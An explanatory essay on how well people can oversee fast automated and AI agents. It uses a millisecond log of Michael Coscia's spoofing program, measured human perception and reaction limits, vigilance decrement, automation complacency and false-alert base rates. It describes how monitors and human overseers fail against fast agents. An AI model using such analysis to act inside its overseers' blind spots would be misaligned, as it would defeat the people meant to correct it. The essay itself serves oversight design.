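# Human judgment of AI behavior that unfolds faster than people can perceive

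## When an agent acts too fast to watch

Human oversight of automation means that people judge what a machine does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. The practice developed around machines that worked at roughly the pace of the people in charge of them, but many programs now act much faster. Trading software buys and sells within millionths of a second, controllers adjust the magnets around a fusion plasma thousands of times a second, and game-playing programs can issue commands faster than any player can press keys. The AI company Anthropic observes in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that present institutions rest on assumptions about oversight at human speed. Where those assumptions fail, it is an open question what people can still judge about a machine's behavior, and how.

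### Six tenths of a second in the oil market

In the autumn of 2011 the trader Michael Coscia ran an automated program on ICE Futures Europe, a commodity futures exchange. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later fined him about $903,000 for market manipulation, and its *Final Notice* (2013) contains a log of one cycle of the program in Brent crude oil. Times are measured from the program's first order, prices are in dollars a barrel, and a lot is 1,000 barrels.

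| Milliseconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Program places a small buy order: 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 23 | Program places a sell order: 122 lots at 115.89 |
| 122 | Program places a sell order: 85 lots at 115.88 |
| 231 | Program places a sell order: 54 lots at 115.87 |
| 232, 234 | Others sell to the program: 3 lots, then 14, at 115.86 |
| 257, 261, 265 | Program cancels all three sell orders |
| 294 | Program places a small sell order: 17 lots at 115.88 |
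| 316, 423, 550 | Program places buy orders for 99, 88 and 122 lots |
| 579 | Others buy the program's 17 lots at 115.88 |
| 593, 607, 609 | Program cancels all three large buy orders |

A blink lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds. Suppose someone watching the order book, the list of unmatched orders, blinked for 300 milliseconds just as the first order arrived. During the blink, the program placed five orders, bought 17 lots in two pieces, withdrew three orders and switched from buying to selling. The cycle ended 309 milliseconds later. By then the program had placed eight orders and cancelled six, and Coscia had made $340, or two cents a barrel on 17,000 barrels.

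The program's three large sell orders, for 261 lots in all, gave the impression that a great deal of oil was for sale. Other traders, most likely using programs of their own, accepted a lower price, and the program's small buy order bought at that price. The program then withdrew the large orders, none of which had traded, and repeated the trick in the opposite direction.

Coscia's program was an agent in the broad sense of a program that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions, whether it learned to do so or someone wrote its rules by hand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents built on language models run through: plan, act, observe the outcome, repeat. It notes that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops too. An agent's time step is the interval between one decision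 and the next. A log shows it only roughly, because one decision can produce several actions. In the oil trade, the gaps between the program's actions ran from 2 to 127 milliseconds, but the three cancellations at 257, 261 and 265 milliseconds all followed from a single rule.

An overseer is a person responsible for judging an agent's behavior, live or afterwards. A reviewer is an overseer who works from a recording. Both work with units of time that people have no feel for from everyday life. A millisecond is a thousandth of a second, and a microsecond is a millionth. If a microsecond lasted a second, a millisecond would last almost 17 minutes and a second would last about eleven and a half days.

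### Four ways of being too fast

Speeds differ widely even within one market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *The Speed of the Equity Markets* (2013) measured how long orders for corporate stocks stayed in force in the spring of that year. Fewer than 8% of cancellations came within 500 microseconds, no more than a quarter within 50 milliseconds, and 38.7% within half a second. More than a third of all orders stayed in force for at least 5 seconds. The percentages are old, but the spread matters more than the exact figures because overseeing the fastest orders is a different problem from overseeing the slowest.

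The fastest events fall below human temporal resolution, the shortest gap at which a person perceives two events as separate. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of data on one contract, a future on the Nasdaq-100 stock index. The exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. A second system then reported the transactions in data packets, sending at most one about every 7.5 microseconds. At that rate, about 40,000 packets could be sent during a 300-millisecond blink.

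Screens, like human eyes, can be too slow to keep up. Coscia's lawyers, Clement, Murphy and colleagues (2018), cited exchange data in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to the US Supreme Court showing that the price of gold futures changed 89 times in one second, including 85 times within 30 milliseconds. An ordinary screen, which redraws 60 times a second, could have shown at most two of those 85 prices.

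Other events are slow enough to see but end before anyone can act on them. This happens when a person's reaction time is longer than the time budget. Reaction time is the delay between an event and a person's first response to it. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which a response still helps. For whoever sold to Coscia in the oil trade, the first sign was the large sell order at 23 milliseconds, and the last useful moment came just before the sale at 232, which left a budget of 209 milliseconds. For most of that time, the order looked like any other big order. *United States v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeals court opinion that upheld Coscia's criminal conviction, cites testimony that the trading firm Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds of trading with him.

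Having more time may let people respond without giving them enough time to think. Someone who sees an order stand for 5 seconds has time to cancel it, but deciding whether to cancel it can easily take longer, because they need to know what the order is for and what the program did before it. Agents that stop and ask for permission can put their overseers in the same position if many requests arrive in quick succession. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests erode scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, adopt a definition of human control as the capacity to make informed choices within adequate timeframes. An overseer who approves on reflex makes a choice within the timeframe, but that choice may not be informed.

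Speed can also defeat an overseer when each action is easy to follow but there are too many to review. Teams of language-model agents are the current example. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In 11 days it produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of nearly 14 lines a second, day and night. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it all. The pace has since increased. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof, and Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives the time as 30 hours.

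Nobody has to read all of that proof to trust it, because the computer has checked it. Much of what agents do can't be checked automatically. Reid and colleagues give the example of law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. They call it "oversight saturation" when agents act too fast and at too large a scale for their overseers to keep up.

These conditions are worth distinguishing because fixing one can make another worse. Slow motion separates events that are too close together, but it would only lengthen the backlog of someone with 13 million lines to read. The conditions can also occur together. Coscia's program typically placed and cancelled more than a thousand large orders in a day, so the cycles were both too fast to catch individually and too numerous to review by hand.

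### Action, episode, pattern, limits

How much this matters depends on what the overseer has to judge. The sell order for 122 lots was large for a market where the average displayed order was for 2 lots, but nothing in the order itself marked it as improper. With a good record, a reviewer can take as long as needed to examine a single action like this, because it has a time, a price and a size. But speed makes it easier to match the action with the wrong circumstances. The best available prices changed several times within the cycle, so an overseer who compares the order with prices from a tenth of a second later is judging it in a situation the agent did not face when it placed the order.

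An episode is a sequence of actions with a beginning and an end, such as the full 609-millisecond cycle. It can have a meaning that its parts lack. The large sell orders look like bait only once they start to vanish, 23 milliseconds after the small buy order has finished trading. Judging an episode therefore requires knowing the order of events and the gaps between them, which are harder to make out when everything happens quickly. If a log recorded time only in whole seconds, all 17 events of the oil trade could have the same timestamp, and a reader couldn't tell cause from effect.

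Speed partly helps an overseer judge a general pattern of behavior, because a fast agent produces as many cases in a day as a slow one would in months. The FCA found that over six weeks of Brent trading, 44.5% of Coscia's small orders traded in full, compared with 0.1% of his large ones. Ripple cites similar figures for August to October 2011 from John Redman, the exchange's director of compliance: 0.5% of 24,814 large orders led to trades, compared with about 52% of 6,782 small ones. No one could have seen this pattern by watching; the exchange identified it with a monitoring tool.

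Counting helps only if someone counts the right thing, though. Coscia cancelled 88.5% of all his Brent orders before any part of them had traded. This overall rate was unremarkable, since many high-frequency firms cancel 90% or more of their orders in the ordinary course of business, according to the court record quoted by Clement and colleagues. But his cancellation rates for large and small orders were unusually different. Redman testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate.

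People can inspect an agent's limits before it acts. A preset limit is a bound, such as a maximum order size, that people fix in advance and a machine enforces while the agent runs. People can also inspect the rules inside a hand-written agent in advance. Coscia's program, for example, cancelled its large orders when a set time had passed, when someone had filled part of a large order, or when the small order had traded completely. A person can read these rules slowly, however fast the program runs. But misreading a rule can do much more harm when the program is fast, because it may apply a bad rule thousands of times before anyone looks at it again.

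Reading a program's rules is also hard because their effect can depend on how they combine. Coscia's lawyers argued that each of the three conditions was a common and permissible feature of trading software, and that may well be true of each one alone. Together, though, they treated large and small orders differently. As the FCA pointed out, the program withdrew the rest of a large order after a partial fill, but did not do this with the small order. If an agent has learned its behavior from experience, there may be no such rules to read, and reviewers can examine only the limits placed on it.

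### Live, afterwards and in advance

Live judgment takes place while the agent is running and the outcome is still open. Only live judgment can prevent a bad outcome in the episode in progress, and it has to fit inside the time budget. Legislators have tended to rely on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use", and it lists a stop button among the means. (Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.) *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 naively assumes that overseers can make sense of an agent's behavior in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions.

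People who judge the behavior afterwards have no deadline. The FCA's *Animated example of Mr Coscia's trading* spreads the 609 milliseconds over a series of slides, and readers can study each one for as long as they need. The slides show the small buy order, the three large sell orders, the trade that sets off the cancellations, and then the same steps in reverse. But the regulator published its decision more than 20 months after the trading had ended, too late to help anyone who had lost money in that cycle.

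However, a judgment that comes too late for each past episode can still stop the pattern. Coscia stopped using the program when he learned of the exchange's concerns during its investigation. A person could also have judged the pattern while it was happening. Another firm, Teza Technologies, lost $10,000 in an hour of trading with him, according to testimony that Ripple cites. An hour, unlike 209 milliseconds, is long enough for someone to follow the running totals instead of the individual orders.

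Judging an agent's behavior before it runs has no such deadline either, but it is difficult because the situations in question have not happened yet. A kill function halts an agent or cancels its pending actions at once. For it to work automatically, someone must decide beforehand what should trigger it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can anticipate and specify those triggers for agents that operate in novel circumstances. Their doubt applies less to a trading program with three cancellation rules than to an agent that writes its own plans.

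Liu and Xu describe how the makers of early industrial robots divided the work between engineers, who designed the logic offline, and operators, who monitored the machine online. As an agent gets faster, the operator can do less, and more depends on the people who set its limits beforehand and those who read the record later.

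## Working out what a person can see and do in the time available

How much the operator can still do depends on human limits that psychologists have measured, in some cases for more than a century. These limits range from around 20 milliseconds to over half a second. Each comes from a narrow task, such as watching a lamp or pressing a key. An overseer needs to know which limit applies to the judgment at hand, because detecting a flash is very different from understanding what the agent did.

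### From seeing a flicker to recognizing a position

The critical flicker fusion threshold is the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. In *The speed of sight*, Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) measured it in 88 people aged 18 to 35, who looked down a dark tube at a white LED. Participants first turned a dial to speed up the flashing until the light looked steady, then slowed it from 65 flashes a second until they saw flicker. In a third test, the experimenters chose ten rates around the person's own threshold, showed each five times in random order, and asked whether the light was steady. They set the threshold at the rate where the person saw flicker 80% of the time. This test gave an average of 49.6 flashes a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, but individuals ranged from 34 to 61. When 49 of the participants took the tests three times, differences between people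 accounted for about 80% of the variance in thresholds.

The figure also depends on the set-up and on brightness. Ávila (2024), in *An Arduino-Powered Device for the Study of White Perception*, tested 30 volunteers who watched an LED with one eye from 60 centimeters away, and found an average threshold of only 27 flashes a second. In one data set that Donner (2021) reviews in *Temporal vision*, every tenfold increase in light raised the threshold by about 17 flashes a second, so a dim screen reduces an overseer's temporal resolution.

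The flicker fusion threshold is the rate above which people can no longer see repeated changes in one place. A light flashing faster than this looks the same as a steady light of the same average brightness. If an agent switches an indicator on and off 200 times a second, the overseer sees a steady lamp at half brightness and can't tell that anything is changing.

The eye adds up light over a short period, so a single event can be visible however brief it is, provided it is bright enough. Experimenters measure this period by lengthening a dim pulse until extra length no longer makes it easier to see. Donner compares the effect to photography, where a long exposure picks up faint objects but blurs moving ones. Ávila puts the integration window, within which successive stimuli merge into one, at about 40 milliseconds. In the oil trade, the program cancelled its three sell orders within 8 milliseconds,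 so someone watching the order book would have seen them vanish together.

In a different task, experimenters present two lights or sounds, vary the gap between them and record how often people correctly judge which came first. Practiced observers typically need a gap of about 20 milliseconds, and other people often need more. Attention can also bias the answer. *Decoding time from space*, a review of experiments in which people mark on a dial when they noticed something, describes the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt's argument that people report events as earlier when they are attending to them. If so, an overseer concentrating on an agent's orders may honestly report that an order came before a price change when it came after, and so mistake a reaction to the change for its cause.

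People also vary in how well they judge duration. Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, asked 55 people to estimate how long a dot had stayed on a screen, and to say which of two dots had stayed longer. People with a faster alpha rhythm, an electrical oscillation in the brain of roughly ten cycles a second, gave more consistent estimates. A reviewer's impression that an agent held an order for "about half a second" therefore needs checking against a log, and some reviewers' impressions will be more reliable than others'.

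Recognizing something takes longer than noticing it. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper about building human limits into machines, reports that the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. Recognizing several images at once is harder. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, describe a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw frames of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognized at least one object and most recognized two, but only one person recognized three. An overseer watching 16 changing panels has a very similar task.

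Noticing one event can also make people miss the next. In tests of the attentional blink, people watch a stream of letters or pictures, often about ten a second, and look for two targets. They frequently miss the second if it arrives roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, even though it is in plain view. An overseer who noticed the oil program's purchase at 234 milliseconds would have had trouble noticing the buy order at 550. People also respond more slowly to the second of two demands in quick succession, a delay called the psychological refractory period. Even an overseer who is paying full attention may therefore miss the second of two faults that occur close together, or respond to it late.

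Reaction time includes the response as well as the perception. In a simple reaction test, one light comes on and the person presses one key, which usually takes a young adult 200 to 250 milliseconds. In a choice reaction test, several lights each have their own key. The psychologist William Hick used two to ten lamps in 1952 and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of choices. *Emotions in Pervasive Computing Environments* (2009) gives Hick's law as

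RT = b + a × log₂(N)

where N is the number of equally likely choices and a and b are constants. Each doubling of N adds the same amount of time, a. Zheng and Meister cite a rate of about 5 bits per second from such experiments, one bit being a choice between two equally likely options. That makes a about 200 milliseconds. A panel with eight equally likely responses involves three doublings, so an overseer would take about 600 milliseconds longer to use it than a single stop button.

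The constant varies a good deal between tasks. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reports that reaction time increased by only 32 milliseconds per bit when people responded to a sequence of stimuli in which some transitions were more predictable than others. An overseer whose alerts come in a familiar order might therefore decide faster than Hick's lamp experiment suggests, although the events that matter most in oversight tend to be unfamiliar.

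Experts save time by recognizing patterns where novices see separate pieces. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the standard example of chess masters, who recall positions in chunks that novices lack. But a master is often said to take about 650 milliseconds to notice that a king is in check, which is one of the simplest facts about a position. That is longer than the oil program's entire cycle. Choosing a reply takes longer still, partly because even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, as Zheng and Meister point out. Expertise in human play also may not carry over to an agent that taught itself, since its patterns may be new to everyone.

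### About ten bits a second

These limits apply to single events or short bursts. Over a longer stretch, what matters is how much information a person can take in and act on per second. Zheng and Meister estimate about 10 bits, and they get there by counting only the differences in behavior that matter to a task. In their notation, the information in an action is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting H(A|C) from H(A) removes noise, such as a typist striking a key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91.

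Zheng and Meister's main example is typing. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. To check that slow fingers were not the cause of this low rate, they looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorizing binary digits managed about 5 bits per second, and a champion at memorizing the order of a pack of cards managed about 18. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions a minute in intense battles, but many of those key presses repeat the same order, so Zheng and Meister estimate their rate at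 no more than about 17 bits per second.

By the same kind of calculation, the color-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times as much information as the person acts on.

The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. The same survey gives rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognizing line drawings. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates only 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the goal-directed selection of what to attend to and how to respond. Oversight is probably more like cognitive control than like typing, so 10 bits per second may be too high.

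*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarizes the main published objection to the estimate, a comment by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate." Zheng and Meister had anticipated an objection about unconscious processing and calculated that kittens raised among vertical stripes had learned only about 2 bits about the angles around them as their brains adapted. But that calculation covers what a brain learns about its surroundings, not the moment-to-moment control of a body.

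The dispute matters much more for an overseer with a joystick, who may correct a drifting machine by trained reflex, than for one who has to decide whether an order was honest. Sauerbrei called the argument for a low rate on conscious tasks "pretty airtight."

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) also cautions that the existing estimates all come from people using a natural body and a fixed task interface. A new interface might not raise the rate, but it can change what the bits describe. An overseer can use ten bits for the details of one order or for a summary of thousands.

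Suppose an order can be to buy or sell (1 bit), at one of 16 prices (4 bits), in one of 32 sizes (5 bits), with every option equally likely. Each order then carries 10 bits, so the oil program's eight orders would carry 80 bits. Identifying which order each of its six cancellations removed would add at most 3 bits per cancellation, for a total of up to 98 bits in 609 milliseconds. A person would need about 10 seconds to take this in at 10 bits per second, or about 2.5 seconds at 40 bits per second, which is around the rate of reading. Judging whether the trade was proper would take additional time.

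### How often a person has to look

An overseer can often follow a quantity, such as an agent's total position or the temperature of a machine, instead of every action. *Expectancy or Salience?* describes experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which the engineering psychologist John Senders studied how people do this. Participants watched four or six dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, and pressed a switch whenever any pointer passed a set angle. Each pointer had its own bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement. Roughly speaking, a pointer with a high bandwidth moves quickly and passes the set angle often.

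Senders's simplest model, the periodic sampling model, borrows a theorem from signal processing. To reconstruct a signal whose highest frequency is W cycles a second, an observer must sample it at least 2W times a second. A wave has one peak and one trough in every cycle, and someone who looks less than twice a cycle can keep missing one of them and take a rapid swing for a slow drift. (Recording equipment that samples too slowly makes the same error.)

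The eyes set the other side of the calculation. In reading, according to Zheng and Meister, each fixation, the pause of the gaze on one spot, lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. That allows at most F = 4 to 5 looks a second. Setting 2W equal to F gives

W = F / 2 = 2 to 2.5 cycles a second

as the fastest signal a person can follow by taking one reading at each look.

An agent's output can easily change faster than a person can follow. If the agent makes r decisions a second and can reverse itself at every one, its output can swing back and forth up to r/2 times a second, and a person would need r looks a second, one per decision, to follow it. Following an agent that acts 10 times a second would take more than twice as many looks as a person can manage. An agent that acts 1,000 times a second acts 250 times during one 250-millisecond fixation.

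With several displays, the looks have to be shared. The requirement becomes

2W₁ + 2W₂ + … + 2Wₙ ≤ F

and if all n displays are equally fast, each can have a bandwidth of at most F/(2n). At four looks a second, an overseer can follow four displays at 0.5 cycles a second each, six at 0.33, or ten at 0.2. Ten displays at that limit would each complete one swing every five seconds. Mixed displays draw on the same supply. Signals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 cycles a second need three looks a second between them, which is feasible, but adding a fifth at 0.6 raises the demand to 4.2.

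Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020) review three versions of the model in *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* and report that the central finding, a linear relationship between a signal's bandwidth and how often people look at it, held up in a replication with modern eye-tracking equipment. People do look more often at dials that change faster, but they may still not look often enough.

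The figure of 2 to 2.5 cycles a second is also less firm for one display than for several. Someone watching a single pointer sees it move throughout each fixation, and can notice shaking that is far too fast to read. With several displays, they have to look away from one to see another, and can miss what happens on the first in the meantime. However, noticing that a pointer is past a limit may take fewer looks than reconstructing its whole path, if it stays past the limit for a while. All this assumes the overseer keeps looking, which people do less reliably as a watch goes on.

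### Adding up one response

To turn these limits into a time budget, suppose an overseer is looking at the right part of the screen when an agent starts to go wrong. The overseer uses a mouse to select one of four equally likely responses: let the agent continue, reduce its maximum order size, cancel its pending orders, or halt it.

Detection takes about 40 milliseconds, if the integration window is a fair guide. Recognition takes about 250 milliseconds, since most people in the 1956 experiment identified two drawings in half a second. Choosing among four responses takes 400 milliseconds, since the choice involves 2 bits and Hick's rate is 5 bits per second.

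The time needed to move a pointer to a target depends on the target's distance and width. A common measure of the difficulty, in bits, is log₂(distance/width + 1). For a button 2 centimeters wide and 14 centimeters from the pointer, the difficulty is log₂(8), or 3 bits. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports rates of 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse. At 5 bits per second, the movement takes 600 milliseconds.

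| Step | Time (ms) | Actions by an agent at 10 a second | At 1,000 a second | At 100,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 | 0.4 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Recognition | 250 | 2.5 | 250 | 25,000 |
| Decision | 400 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Movement | 600 | 6 | 600 | 60,000 |
| Total | 1,290 | about 13 | 1,290 | 129,000 |

The total is rough. It may be too long because it assumes that the steps do not overlap, but it also treats the decision as a choice between known keys and allows no time for working out what the agent is trying to do. An overseer who watches four displays and makes four looks a second sees each display once a second, so a problem goes unseen for half a second on average. That delay brings the response time to about 1.8 seconds.

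Decision and movement take up most of the time, so a faster screen would help very little. Putting a physical button under the overseer's hand would save most of the 600 milliseconds, and cutting the choices from four to two would save another 200. With one alarm, one button and no choice to make, the overseer needs only a simple reaction, which takes about 250 milliseconds. Even that is too slow for the oil trade, where whoever sold to the program had only 209 milliseconds. This setup also leaves the overseer doing little more than relaying the alarm to the button, which a machine can do faster.

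How quickly the damage grows can matter more than how many actions an agent takes before a person responds. An agent that acts 100,000 times a second may do no harm for several minutes, while one that acts twice a second may do something irreversible on its first move. Citadel's loss of $480 in 400 milliseconds works out at $1,200 a second, so a response time of 1.29 seconds would have cost about $1,550 if the losses had continued at that rate. A firm might well accept that loss, but it would have to decide very differently about an agent that could lose $1,200 in a millisecond.

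The table below applies these figures to an overseer who is already watching, assuming the display shows the agent's output as it happens.

| Agent's speed | What the overseer has to judge | Time budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions a second | One action, final once the next begins | 100 ms | Perceivable as a change, not answerable |
| 10 actions a second | A run of 30 actions going steadily wrong | 3 s | Perceivable and answerable |
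| 1,000 actions a second | One action in a continuous stream | 1 ms | Neither |
| 1,000 actions a second | A burst of 200 actions that leaves a visible result | 200 ms | Perceivable as one event, not answerable |
| 1,000 actions a second | A running total drifting toward a limit | 10 s | Perceivable and answerable |
| 100,000 actions a second | One action in a continuous stream | 0.01 ms | Neither |
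| 100,000 actions a second | The order of two actions a millisecond apart | 1 ms | Neither |
| 100,000 actions a second | A running total drifting toward a limit | 10 s | Perceivable and answerable |

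## Watching a fast agent live

No one can follow individual actions at these speeds, so a live watcher looks at summaries such as gauges, running totals, and automatic alerts when a number looks wrong. Someone has to choose beforehand what to count, and that choice limits what the watcher can notice. In the oil trade, a gauge of the program's position (what it had bought and not yet sold) would have read zero except between 232 and 579 milliseconds. If the gauge refreshed once a second, it had about a 35% chance of showing the position. An order counter would have shown eight placed and six cancelled afterwards, however slowly it refreshed. Separate counters for large and small orders would, over many cycles, have shown the contrast that eventually exposed Coscia.

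Even the best display needs someone to look at it, often through hours in which nothing goes wrong.

### Long watches and rare events

In the Second World War, British radar operators were missing German submarines that showed on their screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* dates the research on this problem to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the operators' working conditions. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip. Only one movement in a hundred was a skip, but anyone who was looking could see it easily.

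Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Performance also improved sharply when people got a telephone message an hour into the watch encouraging them to try harder. But warning people about a "danger zone" in which they should expect more signals made no difference, so telling an overseer that the next hour matters may not help much.

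There are several possible reasons why a tired watcher reports fewer signals, and they call for different remedies. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of attempts to tell them apart, mostly with signal detection theory. In this theory, every event leaves the watcher with an impression of some strength. Real signals leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the watcher needs a criterion, a strength above which to report a signal. The watcher's sensitivity is

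d′ = (μₛ − μₙ) / σ

where μₛ and μₙ are the average strengths for signals and for ordinary events, and σ is the spread of each range. If d′ falls, the watcher has become worse at telling signals from ordinary events. If the criterion rises, the watcher can still tell them apart but has become reluctant to speak up, so correct reports and false alarms both become rarer.

Early experiments disagreed about which of these happens. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. Some researchers proposed that sensitivity suffers mainly when events come quickly, which would be a problem for anyone watching a busy display. Klein and Feltmate report that others have recently challenged this, partly because a watcher who looks away or daydreams can produce similar figures. Overseers who have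 become reluctant to report need an easy way to raise a doubt, and those who have stopped looking need a break or an interruption. In one experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

People are also more likely to miss signals that are rare. In another experiment from the 1960s, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger. The experimenters varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rare, people were less likely to report them, and also raised fewer false alarms. A well-tested agent may go wrong far less often than 2% of the time.

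### Relying on automation that usually works

Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do, but most overseers have other work, and an automatic system does much of their checking. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this arrangement in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant was supposed to step in. For some participants, the automation caught a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions, while for others it switched between those rates every ten minutes.

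People whose automation stayed constant noticed only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation kept changing noticed about 82%. Researchers call it complacency when people check a machine less than its failures warrant because they have come to rely on it. The effect depended on having other work to do, since people whose only task was watching the gauges caught most failures with either kind of automation. An overseer of a fast agent is more likely to work under the conditions that led to complacency, with a system that has behaved consistently for months and many other tasks to do.

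Findings from real or simulated cars are less uniform. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when automation was on. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload with automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that monitoring is a poor job to leave to people. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. But operators who no longer run the process lose the skill and the feel for it that they need in an emergency. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can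 judge only whether the results look acceptable, much like an overseer watching a gauge.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested part of this argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Johnson (2025) summarizes the result as a trade-off in which higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced people's awareness of the situation and made them worse at recovering from failures. Psychologists call the last two effects the out-of-the-loop problem. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analyzing information and selected actions, as every agent in the sense used here does.

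Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, where behavior emerges from many interacting parts. Their doubt weakens any numerical forecast for a workplace such as a trading floor, but it gives no reason to expect people there to recover from failures better than the experiments suggest.

### How long it takes to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers retake control, with 4,556 participants, almost all in simulators. A car drove itself until it requested a takeover or met a hazard, and the experimenters timed the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, about twice the 1.29 seconds estimated above for an overseer already looking at the right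 part of the screen. In 2.72 seconds, a car at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 76 meters.

Average takeover times in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the differences can inform the design of an overseer's workstation. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. In the few studies that compared types of request, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the request than when they could only see it. Rehearsal may also help overseers, since drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over.

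However, these times reflect how much time drivers had as well as how fast they could respond. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget, and the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) also cites 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. Simulator studies may therefore overstate the delay, at least for drivers who expect trouble.

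Neither average is a safe time budget. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a budget equal to the average would give a substantial minority of drivers too little time. A very long budget is also risky, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests in which two real cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane.

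These studies measure the time until the driver's first action, whether or not it was the right one. A driver who looks up can often see at once what is wrong, but a person watching a trading agent sees numbers on a screen and may need much longer to work out what the agent has done.

### Why most alerts are false

A program can monitor an agent continuously and alert the overseer when needed, which can reduce the need for sustained human attention. But when faults are rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts.

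Suppose a program examines each second of an agent's activity during an eight-hour day, which makes 28,800 checks. One second in 10,000 contains a real fault. The detector raises an alert for 99% of the faults and for only 1% of the seconds in which nothing is wrong. The probability that an alert is real is then

P(fault | alert) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of seconds with a fault, h is the detector's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. With p = 0.0001, h = 0.99 and f = 0.01, the answer is just under 1%. On an average day there are about 3 faults and 288 false alerts, or one false alert every 100 seconds.

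If each alert takes a minute to check, the overseer spends almost five hours a day on them. Because 99% of the alerts are false, the overseer learns to dismiss them unread, including the real ones, which look the same when they arrive.

The obvious remedy is a stricter detector, but it would also miss more of the events it is meant to catch. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how many more. If a detector's scores are normally distributed, its sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a probability into standard deviations from the mean. The detector in the example has a d′ of 2.33 + 2.33, or about 4.65. The table below shows the effect of a stricter criterion at that sensitivity.

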